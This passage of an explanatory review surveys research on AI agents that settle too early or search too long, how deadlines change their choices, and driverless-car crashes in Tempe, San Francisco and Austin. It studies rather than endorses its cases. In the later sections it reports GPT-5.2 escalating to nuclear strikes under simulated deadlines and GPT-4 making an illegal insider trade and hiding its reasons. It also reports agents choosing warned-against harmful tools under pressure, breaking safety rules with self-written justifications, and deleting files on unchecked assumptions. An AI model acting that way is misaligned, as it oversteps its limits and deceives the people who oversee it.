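Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, tested agents on a task closer to ordinary work than reading digits in a window: shopping in nine simulated online marketplaces. Each task asks for a product that meets certain requirements and is best on certain points, such as the lightest laptop under a price limit, and exactly one product qualifies. Every task has two versions with the same products and facts. One is neutral, and the other promotes different products through common sales tactics, such as sponsored placement, claims of scarcity and costs that appear late. The marketplaces contain no false statements, and the agent can find every relevant fact before it buys.

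Across five model families, agents bought the right product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral version and 17.3% in the steered version. More reasoning helped in small catalogues of about 70 products, where it raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate under steering from 51.7% to 90.0%. In a catalogue of 2,112 products, the same model's success rate at high reasoning effort fell from 90% to zero. In all 50 runs, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and chose a product that met the basic requirements but was not the best.

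Stopping after a few good options is sensible if the first page is a fair sample of the rest. An agent that learns this shortcut in shops with a neutral product order will have a rule that fails when the seller chooses the order. Li and colleagues found that position also affected how agents judged the products they had seen. Moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot raised the number of runs in which agents looked at it from 45 to 60 out of 60, and the number in which they bought it from 0 to 48.

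Another experiment changed only the point at which a price appeared. The search results gave the true price of the basic model, but the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product's own page. GPT-5.6-Terra, at low reasoning effort, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, always the one whose full price appeared late. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the wrong product in about one in six runs, and it never did so when all the steering was off.

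Li and colleagues identified 23 runs in which the agent found the right product but rejected it after misreading, forgetting or misjudging a fact. Most often, the agent mistook the list price for the price the user would pay. The runs came from 19 combinations of model, task and marketplace version. In 13 of those combinations, the same model succeeded on another attempt, so these errors were less systematic than the failure to look beyond page one.

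Agents also settled questions that the user had left open. If a request named two preferences without ranking them, GPT-5.6-Sol tended to treat the one mentioned first as more important. In 45 of 50 runs, it bought the inspected product that best met the first preference. When the researchers swapped the order, it followed the new first preference in 41 of 50 runs.

To test remedies, the researchers added to the agent's software a fixed list of the user's requirements, drawn up before browsing, and an optional check before buying, in which the agent has to justify from evidence that it has searched enough and that no missing fact could change the choice. With both additions, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the right product in 12 of 15 runs in the large catalogue. Written advice to do the same things produced only 2 successes in 15. The researchers measured effort in the smaller catalogue, where the advice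 added nearly as many extra steps as the software changes did. Most of the improvement came from the check, which produced 10 successes on its own, compared with 1 for the list.

The check is less useful to a weak model. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in only 4.2% of its runs with both additions. Further training raised this to 22.9%, partly by having a stronger model supply the right action in situations the smaller model had reached by itself. This is a standard way to teach an imitator to handle situations that the expert's recordings don't cover.

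### Editing when nothing needs to change

An agent built to produce something may rarely choose to leave things alone, even when that is the right decision. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gave agents either a software change or a complaint about the software's manual, and asked them to update the manual if necessary. Of the 117 tasks used for the main results, 82 needed an edit and 35 did not.

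| Agent's model | Made an edit when one was needed | Left the manual alone when it should | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 29% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 49% | 81% |
| GLM 5.2 | 84% | 83% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 86% | 81% |

An agent that always made an edit would be 70% accurate on these tasks, only six points below GPT-5.5, so plain accuracy would give developers little reason to train agents to abstain. Liu and colleagues instead use a score that combines edit quality with the rate of correct abstention and is zero for an agent that never abstains. GPT-5.5 scored lowest of the seven agents tested, although its edits were among the best.

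Unneeded edits to the manual often began with a misleading clue, such as an internal part of the program whose name sounded like a user feature. Once the agent decided to edit, it looked for a place to put the new text and didn't reconsider whether the manual needed it, even after finding evidence that the text wasn't needed.

Some agents made the opposite error for a similar reason. They searched the manual for a feature, found nothing, and concluded that the maintainers had left it out on purpose. The search would also have found nothing if the maintainers had left it out by accident.

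Liu and colleagues also looked for the causes of poor edits in the records of 1,267 runs. In 33.1%, the agent hadn't looked at the decisive evidence and had made a plausible assumption instead. In 30.1%, it had stopped at the first page that seemed suitable and left other affected pages out of date. In 27.3%, it had settled on a narrow reading of the task before it finished investigating. A run could be counted under more than one cause.

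These runs were not especially short. The amount of work an agent did was almost unrelated to task difficulty, with rank correlations of about 0.03. An agent can stop investigating early and then spend a long time polishing an incomplete answer, so a long run doesn't mean the agent searched thoroughly.

Some of the labels are uncertain. The researchers marked some tasks as needing no edit only because nobody had updated the manual within 90 days, but somebody may have forgotten to update it. Each agent attempted each task only once, and two of the paper's authors work for a company that builds documentation agents.

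Liu and colleagues offer two possible reasons why agents stop investigating early, but tested neither. Training may reward only the final result and give no credit for the steps that led to it. Judging when the evidence is sufficient may also be hard in itself. They cite two studies as signs of this difficulty. In SeekBench, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. CaRT showed that models may rely on superficial stopping rules, such as how many turns have passed, instead of checking for the deciding fact.

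### Filling in what the user left out

When a request is incomplete, the agent could often find the missing evidence by opening a file or asking the user. *JUST DO IT!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) includes 30 computer tasks with deliberate gaps or ambiguities among its 90. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy up the files by running a script in the current folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and the script deleted all the files.

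Averaged over nine models, the agents showed an intention to act on unwarranted assumptions in 74.0% of these tasks and did so in 42.6%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of intention, at 56.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 90.0%. Instructions to consider the context or to pause and reflect lowered the rates for the full set of tasks but left substantial risk. The researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably produced the failure, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in everyday use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Another language model judged the runs, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in about 94% of cases in a sample of 48 runs, all by one agent.

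In conversation, a model that waits may be given the facts it lacks. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average than when they got the whole instruction at once. Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs, and much less from a fall in the models' best results. Models often proposed a full solution before they had all the facts, then built on it when later facts should have made them start again. They scored about twice as high when they made their first attempt late in the conversation as when they made it in the first fifth of the turns. Late attempts had more facts to work with, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm the early attempt itself did.

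Doctors call settling on a diagnosis too early premature closure. *Evaluation and Mitigation of the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Decision-Making* (Hager, Jungmann et al., 2024) tested models on the records of 2,400 real hospital patients with one of four abdominal conditions. The models had to request examinations and tests before giving a diagnosis. They often failed to order the tests recommended in medical guidelines, and diagnosed less accurately than when they were given the information without having to request it. Their diagnoses were also sensitive to the order in which information arrived, which should make no difference. All the models were open models from the Llama 2 generation, so the size of the effect may be different for current ones.

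### How a guess becomes a fixed premise

An early guess does more harm when later steps treat it as settled. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of connecting the parts of an agent system encourages this. One part interprets a request, another searches, another acts, and they pass each other finished outputs such as a search query, a database entry or a command. These outputs record which option a part chose but not how close the choice was.

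Suppose one part of a system works out which folder the user means by "the old backups", and a second part deletes it. Whether the first part puts the probability of its best guess at 95% or 51%, it passes on the same instruction to delete that folder. The second part can't distinguish the two cases, and a complete, correctly formatted command looks reliable. Shi and colleagues call the result confidence laundering. The second part can estimate the risk itself, but without the alternatives that the first part considered.

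A confidence score would distinguish an answer the model is 95% sure of from one it is 51% sure of. Shi and colleagues consider such a score too crude, because a single number doesn't indicate whether to ask the user, search again or try another tool. They propose passing on some of the model's internal numerical state as well. In a test with a small model, Qwen-1.5B, that state gave a more accurate estimate of the model's uncertainty than its answer, a confidence score or a written explanation did.

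The paper is mainly a conceptual argument, and this test gives it modest support. The test used only one small model and one set of questions. A component that can detect uncertainty may also still not act on it well, and the method requires access to a model's internals, which many commercial providers don't give. For the backup folders, passing on a note that two folders fit the description would probably be enough.

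A single agent can lose track of the doubt behind its own guesses in the same way. In the digit tests, an agent that had noted "the first digit is a 3" after one doubtful glimpse would later read the note without seeing the glimpse it was based on. This may be why wrong identifications lasted so long, and it may also help explain why the models in Laban and colleagues' conversations kept building on their first attempts.

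### Settling early is not in itself an error

An agent that reaches a conclusion quickly may have enough evidence, just as Wald's test stops early when the evidence is clear. Calling a commitment premature requires showing that further evidence was available and could have changed the decision.

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of settling in a model's internal states. They had Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, answer each of 100 questions ten times by searching for documents. For each question, they compared the model's internal states at the fourth step across the ten runs. When the states were more alike, the runs also varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). Much of this correlation arose because runs that had found the same documents tended to have similar states and similar lengths.

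Similar states did not indicate a correct answer. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity averaged 0.90 for the 62 questions the model usually got right and 0.93 for the 21 on which it usually gave the same wrong answer. That difference could easily be chance, so someone checking only for stability could not tell the consistent errors from the correct answers.

Mehta and Datta also added an instruction to commit to one strategy. Runs varied 28% less with it than with a neutral instruction of the same length, and accuracy was about the same (90.8% compared with 90.2%). They conclude that settling is premature only when it comes before evidence that would have changed the agent's course, which their experiments didn't observe directly. CAVEAT comes closer to showing this, because the better product was on a later page in all 50 runs that stopped on the first page.

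### Looking for too long

Agents also keep searching or asking when they gain nothing by it. GPT-5.6-Terra used 70 of its 78 steps on pairs of digits and still saw less than half of the strokes, because 72% of its moves returned to places it had already visited. The 78 steps were enough to see everything. Similarly, GPT-6.1-sol sent extra messages to customers who had just confirmed what they wanted.

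Attempts to improve an agent can also make it search more without making it more accurate. When Toh and colleagues let Gemini-3.7-Flash keep notes from one pair of digits to the next, it took 52 steps per pair instead of 41. When they also told it whether its answers had been right, it took 64. Its accuracy was 62 to 63% in all three conditions. In most of its failures without notes, it had already seen nearly all of both digits and misread them, so extra looks could add little.

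*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests five models as agents that explore a grid to collect keys and leave by a door. The rules of some squares stay hidden, and hazards spread as the agents explore. The agents can use energy to see further or to reveal unknown squares. Some models held on to early theories about the hidden rules. Some gathered too little information and others too much.

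On the largest grid, GPT-5.2 won 13 of 50 games and GPT-5 mini won 15, a difference too small to show which is better. But GPT-5.2 took an average of 85 steps in its wins, compared with 42 for GPT-5 mini, and its average score in those wins was −28, compared with −2. The longer games exposed GPT-5.2 to more penalties, and the hazards could spread with every extra step.

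## Does being told of a deadline change what an agent chooses?

In the tests with a running clock, agents failed because their environment changed before they had finished computing. A language-model agent can also be given a deadline only as text. Telling the model "you have five minutes to agree" doesn't reduce the computation available for its next reply, but it may change what the model decides.

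An agent can use such a deadline only if it has some measure of the time left. A language model has no clock, and its input doesn't show how much time has passed unless other software adds that information. An agent that is told of a deadline only at the start must therefore estimate the time left from what is in its input, such as the length of the conversation.

### Bargaining without a clock

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested how agents handle deadlines in a negotiation. Two copies of a model, one playing the hiring manager and the other the candidate, negotiate seven issues in a job offer, including salary, holidays and start date. Each has a private table of how many points each outcome is worth to it, and either can walk away and take an outside option worth 4,500 points.

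The agents have 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. The software deducts time for each message at 150 words per minute to imitate speech, and the agents know this rule. In the control condition, they learn the time limit once, at the start. In the other condition, every message they receive also begins with the number of seconds left. The table shows how often two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached agreement in 100 negotiations per condition.

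| Time limit | Told the limit once | Also told the time left at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |

Across all three time limits, the agents agreed in 4% of negotiations without updates on the time left and 32% with them. Their offers were about equally good in both conditions, but they accepted more of them with updates. Failing to agree was clearly a mistake, because the last offers made without updates were worth an average of about 19,500 points to the two sides together, compared with 9,000 if both had walked away.

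The agents were able to negotiate deals. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages in total, the same model reached agreement in 98 to 100% of cases. In the timed negotiations, the agents exchanged about seven messages on average, usually without reaching a deal.

An agent can count the messages in its transcript, but it has to estimate how much time has passed. A typical message in the control condition had 93 words and took 37 seconds at the simulated speaking rate, so six messages took about 223 seconds, plus the time the models spent computing. The agents had the information for this rough estimate but either didn't make it or didn't act on it. Another version of the experiment removed the speaking delay, so only computing time counted. With a 30-second limit, the agreement rate was 1% without time updates and 84% with them. The transcript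 in that version contained almost no information about elapsed time, so even a model good at arithmetic would have needed the updates.

### Knowing the time and acting on it

Poor tracking of time explains only part of the failure. The agents still failed to reach a deal 92% of the time when they had 240 seconds and saw a countdown at every turn. That limit seems to have been long enough. Five messages of the usual length take about 174 seconds to speak, and the version without speech shows that the computing for a whole negotiation could fit into 30 seconds.

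Sehgal and colleagues also replaced the countdown with a fixed reminder that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. The reminder gave no information about the time left, yet it produced more agreements than the countdown did. The agents evidently knew how to hurry a negotiation along, but the countdown often failed to prompt them to do it. Because the reminder appears from the start of the conversation, however much time is left, an agent that obeys it might also hurry when it would do better to hold out.

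The updates produced a statistically significant gain in only five of the ten comparisons by Sehgal and colleagues, who counted a model with different reasoning settings separately. GPT-4.1, which does no separate reasoning, reached the most agreements, and its agreement rate rose from 45% to 72% with updates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged less than 4% over the three time limits in every setting, and its best result at any single limit was 9%. With reasoning switched off, it wrote about 200 words per message, which left room for only about three messages, so its results can't show much about whether it tracks time.

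With reasoning off, the small model Qwen3-8B reached agreement in about 31% of cases, with or without updates. With reasoning on, it wrote about 2,500 tokens before each message, ran out of time after about two messages, and agreed in 0% of cases without updates and 3% with them. Here the deadline did limit computation, as the wall clock does in other tests.

These results come mainly from one type of task, without a human comparison group. A second, harder negotiation gave the same pattern at the longer limits, but agreement rose only from 0% to between 3 and 5%. The result is still useful to designers because the software around an agent has a clock and can easily add the time to each message. This may also help an agent notice stale information. Sehgal and colleagues cite *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which found that agents using tools failed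 to recognise when stored results had gone out of date.

### A nuclear crisis with a last turn

An agent can easily tell how close a deadline is if the deadline is given in turns. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used such deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis, so his results are evidence about what models do when they know time is running out.

Two models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models simultaneously announce an intention and choose an action, which need not match the announcement. They choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. The more aggressive side gains territory, and a lead of five points wins immediately. The models see only descriptions of the actions, but the simulation assigns each one a number: 0 for restoring the original positions, 80 for a full conventional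 assault, 450 for the first actual use of a nuclear weapon and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, and in three of them, a model played a copy of itself. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The table counts wins only in games between different models.

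| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed its behavior much. It used a nuclear weapon in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with a deadline. The median of its most extreme action per game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900. On the last turn of one game it was losing, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover" and chose a limited nuclear strike, which won the game.

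All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, a final warning (950) in one game and a series of smaller nuclear strikes (725) in the other, and a simulated accident turned it into all-out war. Every nuclear-level action in the simulation has a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally moving one to three steps further up the scale. Some of the paper's footnotes describe both outcomes as GPT-5.2's choices. GPT-5.2 still bears some responsibility, though. Even a one-step accident at 950 meant all-out war, so choosing 950 carried at least a 5% risk of it.

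### Did the deadline cause the escalation?

GPT-5.2 played only 12 games against other models, losing all four open-ended games and winning six of the eight with deadlines. If its six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, there would be about a 3% chance that none were open-ended. The mix of opponents also changed. Three of the four open-ended games were against Claude, the strongest player in open-ended games, while five of the eight deadline games were against Gemini. Against Claude alone, however, GPT-5.2 went from three losses without a deadline to three wins with one.

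A more serious problem is that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The open-ended games concerned an alliance or a shift in power between the two states. In one deadline game, the side that struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, defeat meant the end of the nation, and the models were told to consider "all options". Any of this could encourage escalation without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier cause.

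The timing of the three all-out attacks only partly supports Payne's argument. One came on turn 19 of a 20-turn game, when GPT-5.2 was behind. The other two came in the first-strike story by turn 5, with about ten turns left, and being told to strike first explains those better than an approaching deadline does. In support of his argument, he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike story that had no enforced deadline. This is the closest he comes to changing only the deadline, but those rounds aren't among the 21 games. Playing every story both with and without a deadline would answer the question.

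### Was it a mistake?

Under the rules of the simulation, escalating at the end is often the right move, because the opponent can't respond after the last turn and neither side will need its forces again. A side that is behind and stays restrained is certain to lose. Frazier and Yu's best policy also changes as a deadline approaches, for a similar reason. By this standard, GPT-5.2's mistake was staying restrained in the open-ended games while it kept losing territory.

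A real crisis continues after the deadline and its casualties are real, so an agent that reasoned as the models did in the simulation would be making a terrible error. The experiment can't show whether a model would do this, because the models were playing leaders in a fictional conflict with a winner and a loser. Payne points out that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the Cold War setting didn't dictate their conduct. This shows that they play the role differently, but it doesn't show what they would do if they believed the stakes were real. OpenAI has also released newer models since, which may respond differently.

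Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's training to avoid harmful answers made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. His results fit this explanation, but he couldn't test it without access to the details of the model's training. Whatever the cause, the results are a good reason to test a model both with and without deadlines before relying on its restraint.

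GPT-5.2's opponents made the clearer mistake of extrapolating from its earlier turns and giving too little weight to how the deadline would change its incentives. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude led by almost four points. It took GPT-5.2's past restraint as a sign of weak resolve and predicted a demonstration explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities with a nuclear attack and won. Gemini made similar forecasts in two other games, moments before an all-out attack. The evidence was ambiguous, because an opponent that will never escalate looks just like one that is waiting until it has nothing to lose.

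### Do deadlines make agents break rules?

Researchers studied pressure in prompts before agents were common. In *Will LLMs Sink or Swim?*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2024) gave models explicit and implicit pressure prompts across several tasks. The prompts changed the models' decisions considerably, but the effect depended on the task and the model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes another early experiment, in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader under pressure from its manager over results rather than time. It made an illegal trade on inside information and hid its reasons.

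*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tests agents under six types of pressure, including time pressure and a lack of money or resources. An agent has to complete a task with either of two tools. The safe tool returns an error every time. The harmful tool would work, but the instructions warn against using it and explain the damage it would do. Messages then increase the pressure step by step. All six types of pressure made the agents choose the harmful tool more often. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for harmful choices, at 79%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest.

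Because the safe tool never works, an agent that follows the rules can't finish the task. The test therefore measures whether an agent will accept failure, rather than whether a deadline makes it careless when it could have finished properly. When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but kept the same warnings, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Since the names had such a large effect, the way the messages describe the deadline may also affect the result.

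Urgent wording may matter less than a schedule that leaves no time to follow the rules. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) distinguishes the two. In one of its tests, a travel agent is forbidden to book flights, but the user has to arrive by a time that only a flight can meet, so the agent should refuse. Jiang and Tang report that agents under this kind of pressure broke safety rules to complete the task, and that models with stronger reasoning did so faster because they wrote justifications for breaking the rules. They propose keeping signals of pressure from the part of the system that makes decisions. That might work for an urgent tone, but an agent that can't see a real deadline can't plan for it, as the negotiations show.

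Their preliminary test used no urgent messages. Lengthening a travel-planning task to more than 50 steps, or adding errors to its tools, made agents meet fewer of the requirements. But these changes also make the task harder, so the agents may have made more mistakes rather than chosen to cut corners.

Studies that combine several pressures can't isolate the effect of a deadline. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), eight models broke the rules of economic tasks in 8.5 to 40.6% of cases, but these rates combine several sources of pressure. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes a test aimed more directly at skipped checks. The agent gets a plausible summary, but evidence in the original records is missing, outdated or contradictory. A simulated user may then cite a deadline, call the case routine or treat silence as approval. To measure the deadline's effect, researchers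 would have to vary only the mention of the deadline and count how often the agent still opens the records.

Some agents resist other kinds of pressure. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), users pressed agents to make a change that required valid verification, for example by claiming authority or repeating the request. Five models, including two from the GPT-6 family, never made the change without valid verification in their 960 conversations, and they carried out at least 98% of the verified requests. A small model, Ministral 3B, acted without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those followed a claim of authority. These agents had a definite test of whether they were allowed to act. An agent working to a deadline may be easier to rush because it has to judge for itself whether it has checked enough records.

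## What do driverless-car accidents and investigations show?

In the tests so far, researchers chose the deadline and the evidence, and nobody got hurt when an agent failed. Driverless cars face time pressure and ambiguous evidence on public roads. After an accident, investigators can often use the car's data to reconstruct what its software inferred and when. The software usually combines learned parts with hand-written rules, although public records often don't specify which parts were learned.

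### Tempe, 2018: starting again with every new label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a second-by-second account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was in the right lane at just under 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, the same speed as in the earlier example of a car that had to tell a plastic bag from concrete. The woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The table shows how the software interpreted her.

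| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight ahead in the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and straight ahead by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight ahead in the lane to the car's left |
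| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its type. Vehicles and bicycles had the goal of following their lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. The woman's successive positions showed something crossing towards the car's lane, whatever its label, but the software kept discarding them. An agent running Wald's test would make a similar mistake if it reset its lead to zero each time a new observation disagreed with the last.

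The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. Such braking could cause a rear-end collision. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, though not necessarily because the test car had braked needlessly.

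When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard when braking could only soften a collision, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within Uber's limits, because its braking took 1.4 seconds to build up to full strength. The car was nearly 50 metres away when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, so a correct prediction at that moment would still have been in time. When the software recognised the emergency, about 22 metres remained. By the same calculation, braking immediately within the limits would have lowered the speed at impact only to about 35 mph. The discarded tracking history therefore did more harm than the one-second delay. The braking limits also mattered.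 Local police calculated that the car could have slowed at an average of 9 m/s² on that road, which is about enough to stop it in 22 metres.

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but she had been looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation tends to produce.

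Uber had also removed another safeguard. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In Volvo's own simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

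The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the rules about goals, tracking history and braking as features of Uber's design. The investigators described what the classifier did but not whether Uber had trained it, although classifiers of this kind are usually learned. If this one was, a learned component with unstable output was feeding rules that worked only when that output was stable. Uber later made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and let it brake fully even when it could not avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, but this was the company's own estimate for a crash it already knew about.

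### San Francisco, 2023: moving off after the stop

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the crash from their reports and notes that Cruise published only a redacted version of Exponent's analysis.

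Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. That collision happened one car length ahead of the taxi, in the next lane. The taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her, and Exponent concluded that it could not have predicted the accident.

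The taxi then stopped. *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* (Fox Business) lists three errors it made at this point: it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Because it classified the collision as a side impact, it pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The woman was under the car. Fortune (2024) reports that it dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres) and severely injured her.

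The taxi was under little time pressure when it made this decision, because it had stopped and waiting would mainly have blocked a lane. Its evidence fitted two possibilities: something had struck its side, or a person lay underneath. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should pull over only when it is more than 99.99% sure that nobody is there. It had tracked a pedestrian being hit just ahead of it moments earlier, so it had strong reason not to be that sure.

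The published summaries of Exponent's findings don't show whether the software that classified the collision was learned. The pull-over looks like a hand-written response to a side impact, and it would have been reasonable after an ordinary scrape.

The published accounts also need careful reading. Smith (2024), a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. Newspaper accounts may be less reliable than the report. Luu compared five news stories with it and suspected that the writers of four had not read it.

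California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, the department did so partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. A regulator told only about the first collision would study an accident the car could hardly have avoided and miss the later decision, which the car had time to get right.

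### School buses, 2025 and 2026: the car that thought it was in the way

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Between September 2025 and spring 2026, driverless taxis operated by Waymo repeatedly drove past such buses, often after stopping for them.

Waymo gave the cause in a recall notice published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves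 as blocking it and drove on to get out of its way.

A stationary bus may be waiting for children or for the road to clear. Its red lights and stop arm show which, and the cars had stopped for these signals, but their software gave more weight to not blocking the bus. That preference had done no known harm until the predictions it depended on changed. Waymo did not say in its notice whether the predictor was learned. The preference seems to have been a design choice, because Waymo's remedy was to reverse it, so that staying stopped for a bus with active signals took priority over moving out of its way.

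In one of the first cases, on 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, Georgia, a Waymo car on a side street stopped at a school bus and then drove around the front of it. The car passed close to students who were getting off and continued past the stop arm on the other side. Media coverage led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the fault that month. The company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 traffic citations connected to the fault and no collisions.

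The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such incidents. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the district's letter quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were being picked up and dropped off, and Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would. Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman asks what evidence of repeated rule-breaking should make a company suspend its service, and the recall does not settle that question.

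### The remote assistant's answer

On 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after Waymo finished updating its cars, one of them passed another school bus in Austin, this time with a person involved. The account below comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a bus stopped to pick up students on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane between them. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went past. The assistant, who was in Michigan,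 answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The car was right to stop and ask, because it was uncertain and waiting would do little harm. It then left a safe position because the assistant gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake. The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus, too little time, or a misleading impression from the traffic driving past. Until the cause is known, we can't tell whether the assistant faced the same ambiguity as the car or missed something obvious.

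The form of the exchange may have contributed, because a one-word answer conveys no doubt. Shi and colleagues call this problem confidence laundering. The car also acted on the answer while the bus was still displaying the signals the car had asked about.

### Did the recall work?

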